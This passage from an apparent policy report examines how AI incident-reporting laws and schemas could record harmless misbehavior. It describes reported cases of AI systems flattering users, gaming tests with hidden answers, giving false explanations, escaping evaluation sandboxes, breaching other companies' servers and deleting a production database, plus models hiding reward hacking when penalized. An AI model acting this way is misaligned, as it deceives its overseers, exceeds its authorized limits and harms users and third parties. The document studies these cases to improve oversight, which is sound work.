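The framework addresses sycophancy more than either the AI Act or SB 53 does. It groups incidents that share a cause, such as sycophancy, and assesses their combined harm. Incidents count as related if they involve the same model or technical component within about 30 days, a similar use or group of users within 60 days, or the same behavior in different models within 90 days. An official could therefore assess the GPT-4o update together with Incident 1569, in which GPT-4o allegedly reinforced a man's delusions, because the two were 27 days apart. Neither law provides for adding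 up cases that are each below the threshold.

Gomez and Machado tested the framework on ten documented cases and on variations with changed details, such as the number of countries affected. Five of the ten cases led to escalation, two to an alert and three to neither. One of the alerts was for the AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer after he rejected its code. Neither law would clearly have required anyone to report that incident.

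The test also showed that the severity scale, which was designed for tangible losses, handles psychological harm from chatbots poorly. The chatbot case did not reach "severe" in any category despite reports of hospitalizations and deaths. It led to escalation only because the harm seemed to be spreading across borders, which the researchers inferred largely from the products' worldwide use.

Such harm also has no clear end, so a rule that triggers whenever it is present would never stop triggering. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly half a million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT may not have caused these signs, but an official could not treat that many cases as separate emergencies. The proposed solution comes from banking, where firms expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set limit. A regulator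 could similarly require a report when the rate of sycophantic replies to delusional users rises well above its usual level. Developers would first have to agree on what to count and measure it continuously.

Ten cases are enough to find faults in a framework, but not to estimate how often it gives the right answer. The researchers chose the cases and applied their own criteria, and they acknowledge that others might judge some steps differently. None of the ten cases involves a model gaming a test, so the framework has not been tried on that behavior.

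### What happens below the threshold

A legal duty to report some incidents also gives a company a reason to monitor its models and keep records of other behavior, because it has to examine many events that turn out not to be reportable. In California, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. A summary could describe a model that repeatedly tried to hide its actions, even if the developer judged that no single attempt was reportable.

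California also protects employees from retaliation when they report catastrophic risks. This gives some protection to an engineer who thinks the company has misjudged a case of deception, but it is unlikely to help an employee worried that a chatbot flatters its users.

The public will learn much less than the state. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report, but Mayer Brown notes that the report's incident information will be anonymized and aggregated. This may encourage companies to be frank with the office, but researchers probably won't be able to link an incident to a model, compare it with the system card, or check whether a later version behaves better. The number of incidents also won't show how many similar events developers examined and decided not to report.

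California's 15-day deadline also starts when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that seldom reads its agents' logs may never discover the deception that the clause covers, so the deadline may never start.

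## Schemas that record behavior apart from harm, and the case against widening reports

Most reporting laws and forms start with the harm. A few researchers have designed records that start with what an AI system did and note any harm separately, so they can include behavior that caused none.

### Separating conduct from consequence

*The Agent Incident Registry*, by Kumar and colleagues, catalogs 487 events that involved AI agents and became public between 2022 and September 5, 2026. Each record must include a supporting quotation from a source the researchers could retrieve. They set aside another 52 leads that didn't meet this standard.

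The registry has separate fields for facts that other schemas often combine:

| Field | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Who acted | The agent; a person who relied on its output; someone who targeted the AI; no one, because the system only gave a response that someone had drawn out of it |
| How the event surfaced | An attack in the wild; a failure with no attacker; responsible disclosure of a weakness; a research demonstration |
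| Realized harm | Yes, if a real party suffered a consequence; otherwise no |

In the summer of 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live production database during a code freeze, which Kumar and colleagues classify as realized harm. That same summer, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft's assistant Copilot leak private data. Kumar and colleagues classify this as a demonstrated capability because nobody documented any harm to a customer, even though the attack worked on a live product. They count another research demonstration as realized harm because an attacker's code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented.

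Claude Code's false request to Gemini fits this schema better than it fits the OECD's form. A reporter can enter that the agent acted, that there was no attacker, and that no real party is known to have suffered a consequence, all without guessing what was in the video. Sol's cheating in METR's evaluation would be just as easy to enter. The GPT-4o update would probably not qualify, because the registry covers only events with some feature specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority, and ordinary flattery by a chatbot involves neither.

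The registry has no field for the type of misbehavior. Its closest equivalent is a list of ten security risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The list's "rogue agents" category covers both agents that behave deceptively outside their authorized scope and agents that an attacker operates, so the label alone doesn't distinguish the two.

### Whether harmless failures get in

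The registry's rules admit events without harm, and most of its records are of this kind. But they are very unevenly distributed:

| How the event surfaced | Records | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |

The 92 failures with no attacker are the closest match to sycophancy, test gaming and deception, and only five of them did no harm. Agents are unlikely to do harm nearly every time they fail. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm. If the same proportion held for agents, the 87 harmful failures would come with about 400 harmless ones. Agents may well differ from hospitals, but the incidents Shaffer Shane and colleagues found on X also suggest that harmless failures are common, since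 only some of those incidents did damage.

The other rows suggest an explanation. Security researchers have established ways to publish weaknesses that nobody has exploited, and companies often pay them for finding one. A user whose agent lied about running a test has no equivalent. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 types of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, news and court records, but a harmless lie to a user rarely appears in any of them. Harmless cases are therefore recorded mainly when an attacker could exploit them. A registry with a field for harm can accept other harmless cases, but somebody still has to collect them.

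Part of the pattern could also come from how the registry classifies events. METR's finding about Sol was both a failure with no attacker and a research demonstration, but each record can have only one of these labels. The 86 research demonstrations may therefore include some harmless misbehavior. A separate field records what triggered an event and has a value for autonomous action without an adversary, so a search on that field should find such cases.

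The researchers' employer sells security products for AI agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. This may have drawn their attention towards attacks. A second person reviewed every record but could see the existing labels, so the review doesn't show whether two people working independently would classify the events the same way.

Although the registry contains few harmless cases, it shows a gap in how developers test agents. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. An agent could pass them all and still delete a database when no attacker is involved.

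### Causes, and the logs that would show them

Investigators need to know more than what a model wrote before they can call its behavior deception. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose a method for working out why an agent misbehaved. They adopt the OECD's definitions and write that the method works for hazards as well as incidents, so investigators can use it before anyone gets hurt. The last column shows the method applied to three of the four cases.

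| Type of cause | What it covers | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, and the software that connects the model to its tools | The user ratings that rewarded agreement in GPT-4o |
| Contextual factors | The task, the available tools and the available information | Gemini's refusal, which left Claude Code without a transcription |
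| Cognitive errors | Failures in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | Sol's use of hidden answers instead of doing the task |

The types form a chain in which system and contextual factors lead to the cognitive error that comes just before the event. Ezell and colleagues use the GPT-4o update as an example of a system factor. Their list of causes also includes feedback that sets a poor goal, such as winning human approval, which is how a model might learn to flatter.

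"Cognitive error" is an odd term for successful cheating, but Ezell and colleagues define it broadly enough to include an agent that competently does the wrong thing, such as manipulating a user into buying a product. They also warn that the term does not imply a human-like mental state. However, an agent that exploits a grader and an agent that misunderstands its instructions could both have made an error in decision-making, so the categories help explain misbehavior but don't identify which kind occurred.

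The list of evidence is more useful for telling deception from error. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have logs of what the agent received and did, documentation of the system and its recent changes, and information about its tools. In the Claude Code incident, the logs would show whether the user had mentioned people with hearing impairments. The assistant may have passed on a true reason if the user had, but otherwise its chain of thought might show where the explanation came from.

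A chain of thought doesn't always reflect what produced the model's answer, so it is not conclusive evidence. Ezell and colleagues also cite OpenAI research in which penalizing models for reasoning about reward hacking led them to hide the behavior. An investigator therefore has to compare the written reasoning with the model's actions.

The logs may also be unavailable by the time an investigator asks for them. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with some customers not to store them at all. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, extend it if an investigation is necessary, and include only redacted or non-sensitive parts in the report. A harmless lie probably wouldn't prompt anyone to save the logs in time, as a death probably would.

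### A template that still needs a victim

Sidhu and colleagues offer their own reporting template, with a text field for what the system did or failed to do. Reporters are told to describe observable behavior and leave out causal explanations. This suits the three behaviors well. For example, a reporter could write that a model "extracted the expected answers from hidden source code", which METR can support, but would leave out "wanted a high score", which is a theory about the model's motive.

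The template also makes the model's name and version mandatory, unlike the OECD's form, and lets reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. A reporter can submit an initial report and add to it later. Hugging Face, for example, could have reported the intrusion in July and added the attempt to cheat on a test once investigators had established it.

The section on impact is less suitable for harmless cases. Reporters must describe who or what the incident affected and how, and choose at least one type of harm: physical, psychological, financial, environmental, reputational, discrimination, violation of privacy, or "other". The section has no "none" option and no field for whether the harm occurred or was only possible. METR could write "no known harm" under "other", but software that counts harm types would then count Sol's cheating as a harm.

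The omission is surprising because Sidhu and colleagues themselves ask whether potential harm should count and where to draw the line for near misses. Adding a question about whether harm occurred would let the template cover incidents with or without harm, but the type of behavior would still be recorded as free text.

### Severity without damage

A record of harmless misbehavior also needs to show how serious the misbehavior is. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) borrow a way to do this from intelligence agencies, which look for early signs of an attack instead of waiting for it. Their report, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. It defines loss of control as an AI system moving so far outside its authorized limits that its operator can no longer prevent or undo the results.

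The report names seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralization, and gradual drift in a model's behavior. Goal misgeneralization means competently pursuing an aim that worked in training but isn't what the developer intended. The level of warning depends mostly on where the signs appear and how often:

| Level | Conditions |
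|---|---|
| 0 | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that show a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fail, corrections don't work, and harm occurs at scale |

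Levels 0 to 3 do not depend on harm, whereas *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades loss of control by its consequences. Even its mildest grade, "deviation", requires some harm or inconvenience. Sol's cheating might barely qualify as an inconvenience to METR.

In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology assigned Level 2 to the Hugging Face breach, to intrusions by Anthropic's models during evaluations, and to the unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests. It considered the AISI case, which involved fake identities, the most concerning of the three, although it did no known harm. A scale based on damage would have ranked the AISI case below the Hugging Face breach.

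The levels are hard to apply consistently. The institute assigned Level 2 to the AISI case even though it found three signs, which is one of the conditions for Level 4. This suggests that a case must meet more of the Level 4 conditions, perhaps including harm. The description of Level 2 also changed. In February, isolated incidents in real use were enough, but in August the institute said they must also point to the same sign. Claude Code's request to Gemini would be Level 2 under the February description but might not be under the August one.

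Sycophancy is not on the list of signs. The GPT-4o update could count as manipulation, which includes exploiting vulnerable users, but most of its flattery was indiscriminate. Test gaming fits goal misgeneralization better, the term the institute used for the Hugging Face agents. Claude Code's false story and the Hugging Face breach could both be rated Level 2, so the scale can't replace a measure of damage, and a form would need to record the level and the damage separately.

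### Five fields for the four cases

Five additional fields would let reporters describe all four cases on the OECD's form. The fields are based on these designs and on the gaps in the existing forms. No organization has proposed this exact set, and nobody has tested it with reporters.

The first is the type of behavior. Its values would include sycophancy, test gaming and deception, and reporters could choose more than one. It also needs a value for unauthorized action, because "test gaming" alone would poorly describe hundreds of agents breaking into a company.

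The harm status field comes from the registry, but a yes or no is too coarse for the GPT-4o update, which may have hurt people who never reported it. The field would need four values: none known, averted, suspected and confirmed. If a reporter chose "none known", the form would no longer require a type of harm.

The setting could be a test, internal use by the developer, or public use. The Hugging Face breach began in a test and ended on another company's servers, so reporters should be able to add a short comment describing where an incident began and where it ended.

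An evidence field would separate the Claude Code case, which depends on a user's post, from the breach, which several organizations investigated. Finally, a rate field would record how many opportunities the model had to misbehave and how often it did. This field must allow "not measured", since that is the only accurate answer for most user reports.

The table fills in the fields for Sol:

| Field | Permitted answers | GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's evaluation |
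|---|---|---|
| Behavior type | Sycophancy; test gaming; deception; unauthorized action; other | Test gaming |
| Harm status | None known; averted; suspected; confirmed | None known |
| Setting | Test; internal use; public use | Test |
| Evidence | User's account; logs; developer's investigation; outside investigation | Outside investigation by METR |
| Rate | Number of opportunities and number with the behavior; not measured | METR's total attempts and the number with cheating |

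An analyst could now find Sol's cheating without searching through reports of chemical spills and driverless taxis, and would see at once that nobody had reported an injury. If the record for the Hugging Face breach also listed "test gaming" as a behavior type, one search would return both incidents.

Reporters would still disagree about some entries. Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions, so one evaluator might add "deception" while another might treat the hidden code as part of the cheating. Written examples would settle some borderline cases, but not all. The fields also leave out whom the model deceived, which matters when the target is another AI system. Reporters could note the target in the description, at least until there are enough cases to justify a list of targets.

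### What near misses have taught other industries

Several researchers favor reporting events that hurt nobody. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) propose combining mandatory reports from organizations, voluntary reports from professionals, and reports from the public. They point out that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Dixon and Frase later argued for mandatory reporting of all incidents and near misses, regardless of severity.

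Wei and Heim examined nine safety-critical industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. In a hospital study they cite, fewer than 1% of incidents did major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. An organization that records only injuries therefore has far fewer cases to learn from. There is also evidence that reducing near misses reduces harmful events.

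The hospital figures are good evidence about near misses, but Sol's cheating was not a near miss, so they can't show whether recording it would prevent an injury.

The case for recording such behavior depends on whether it also appears in more dangerous settings. The Institute for Security and Technology describes an internal OpenAI model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Instead, it spent about an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment so that it could post a public code submission. This did no reported damage, but there is little reason to think a model that did this would stay out of another company's servers. Developers could learn from the case before anyone is harmed.

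However, similar behavior does not always lead to similar harm. Most flattery probably just pleases people. The rate of a behavior could show whether it was becoming more common, but we would also need harm records from the same model to tell whether that was dangerous.

### Too many reports and misleading totals

Sidhu and colleagues warn that broader mandatory reporting could burden both reporters and the authorities, especially if people must review every report. Wei and Heim caution that a low threshold could flood a system with reports of little use, and that product complaints could crowd out safety problems. If every instance of cheating had to be reported, 100,000 test runs would produce 12,600 reports at the 12.6% rate that AISI measured for Sol.

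The developer or an evaluator could file one record with the rate at which the model looked for an answer key, and describe a few attempts that revealed something new. Describing all 12,600 attempts is unnecessary. This approach would not work for individual users, who usually have only one case to report, but their reports could remain voluntary.

Large numbers of reports are also manageable if someone pays for the staff. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for American aviation, has received more than two million reports since 1975, or roughly 40,000 a year. Duplication is a more avoidable burden. Wei and Heim note that 22 American federal agencies have created at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents. Adding a few questions to an existing form would therefore make more sense than creating another system with its own definitions.

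Including harmless cases could also make totals misleading. In the registry, 184 of 487 records (38%) involve realized harm. Kumar and colleagues explain that this figure mostly reflects the mix of attacks, failures, disclosures and demonstrations in the records. Among the 336 events in which a generative AI agent acted, the share was 24%, but it rose to 40% when they removed the ten largest sources. The 24% figure therefore reflects who publishes reports more than how dangerous agents are.

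A separate field for harm largely solves this problem for researchers, who can count only confirmed harm no matter how many harmless cases are added. The public is harder to protect, because a journalist may still quote the combined total. A database could reduce that risk by publishing separate totals for cases with and without confirmed harm, and no combined figure.

### Arguments about intent

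Words like "deception" and "cheating" suggest that a model meant to do something wrong. A developer may see the same event as a software fault or a mistake by whoever wrote the prompt. If a database publishes the accusation first, the developer will have trouble getting rid of it.

One of Anthropic's evaluations shows how hard this can be to settle. Mythos 5 was taking a hacking test whose prompt said it had no internet access, although it did. During the test, it published a software package that ran on 15 real systems. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that the model first wrote in its reasoning that this would be an actual attack on the real internet and was "not okay". It then concluded that the environment was staged, and it went ahead.

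One reader might conclude that the model rationalized breaking a rule, while another might think it drew a reasonable conclusion from a false prompt. The institute classifies the event as unauthorized acquisition of resources, while Anthropic described the incidents as a misunderstanding with its evaluation partners. The institute also asks what the evaluation prompts said, because the answer would help distinguish the model's behavior from poor instructions.

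A form can avoid most of this dispute by requiring reporters to separate conduct from interpretation. They could enter the model's statement, the log that contradicts it, and the instructions the model had received, so that other people could check and contest the label "deception". The registry has a flag for disputed records, which Kumar and colleagues use for events in which it is debatable whether the agent acted. They calculate that the share of agent actions with realized harm ranges from 27% to 42%, depending on how one resolves the disputes.

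This works less well when a label has legal consequences, because companies have reason to dispute a vague word that determines whether they must report. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers facing unclear requirements denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled cars for the exact problems the regulator had identified. A duty to report all "deception" could produce similar disputes, whereas a voluntary report with a disputed label would do little damage to the rest of the data. The objection about intent therefore justifies caution about mandatory reporting, but it does little to justify leaving the field off a form.

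### Penalties for developers who look hardest

After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which its models had reached other organizations' systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. That is about one run in 23,500, and a company that never reviewed its runs would have no such cases to report.

A rate would make the comparison somewhat fairer because readers would see that Anthropic had examined 141,006 runs. The other company would have to enter "not measured", which should reassure readers less than a small number would. But rates don't remove the penalty entirely, because harder tests and closer reading of logs can still produce higher rates.

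Confidential reporting might help more. Reports to the aviation system do not identify the reporter, and the aviation regulator generally can't use them for enforcement. Wei and Heim cite these protections among the reasons for the system's success. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit reports if lawyers could not obtain them in court.

The aviation model has failed in the railroad industry, though, where only 23 of about 800 American companies joined a similar system that NASA also ran. AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information, and the industry has almost no unions to help run such a program. Wei and Heim doubt that developers would participate as airlines have.

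Wei and Heim note that companies may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear that lawyers will use their reports to hold them liable. This would undermine the proposal by Ezell and colleagues, which depends on complete logs. A badly designed duty to report harmless misbehavior could therefore leave investigators with less information when something harmful happens.

This objection is the hardest to answer. The best available reply is to separate learning from punishment. Wei and Heim find that reporting systems rarely do both well, because people are reluctant to report mistakes to an agency that can fine them. Regulators could keep mandatory reports for serious harm, while an organization without enforcement powers collected reports of harmless misbehavior. Some developers would not take part, but reports from the others would add cases that the public databases now miss.

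### Leaving the findings to system cards and flaw reports

One could argue that developers should disclose misbehavior that caused no harm in system cards and research papers rather than in incident reports. Incident databases could then remain records of events with victims, which are easier for the public to understand.

Such accounts are hard to compare. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the disclosures about OpenAI's, Anthropic's and AISI's tests differed in detail, and asked what a standard disclosure form should look like. Even organizations that want to be open may leave out the number of runs or the wording of a prompt. A short common form could supplement the system card.

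Flaw reports are a stronger alternative. Like the AI Incident Database's issues, they describe a weakness in a system. The registry's 199 responsible disclosures suggest that people report flaws before anyone exploits them. Wei and Heim add that only experts may be able to discover some AI hazards, and that these experts might need a different reporting channel from ordinary users. METR's finding about Sol would suit such a channel.

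Flaw reports suit misbehavior less well once a developer has responded. A company can often patch a security weakness and close the report, but Wei and Heim note that AI safety problems may be harder to fix in the model itself. A report on sycophancy, for example, would have to stay open because each new version would need new measurements.

Separate lists would also need links between them. The attempts that OpenAI's earlier models abandoned would belong in a flaw report, and the break-in at Hugging Face would belong in an incident report. If the two records used the same terms for behavior and referred to each other, someone investigating the break-in could find the earlier attempts and see what had changed.
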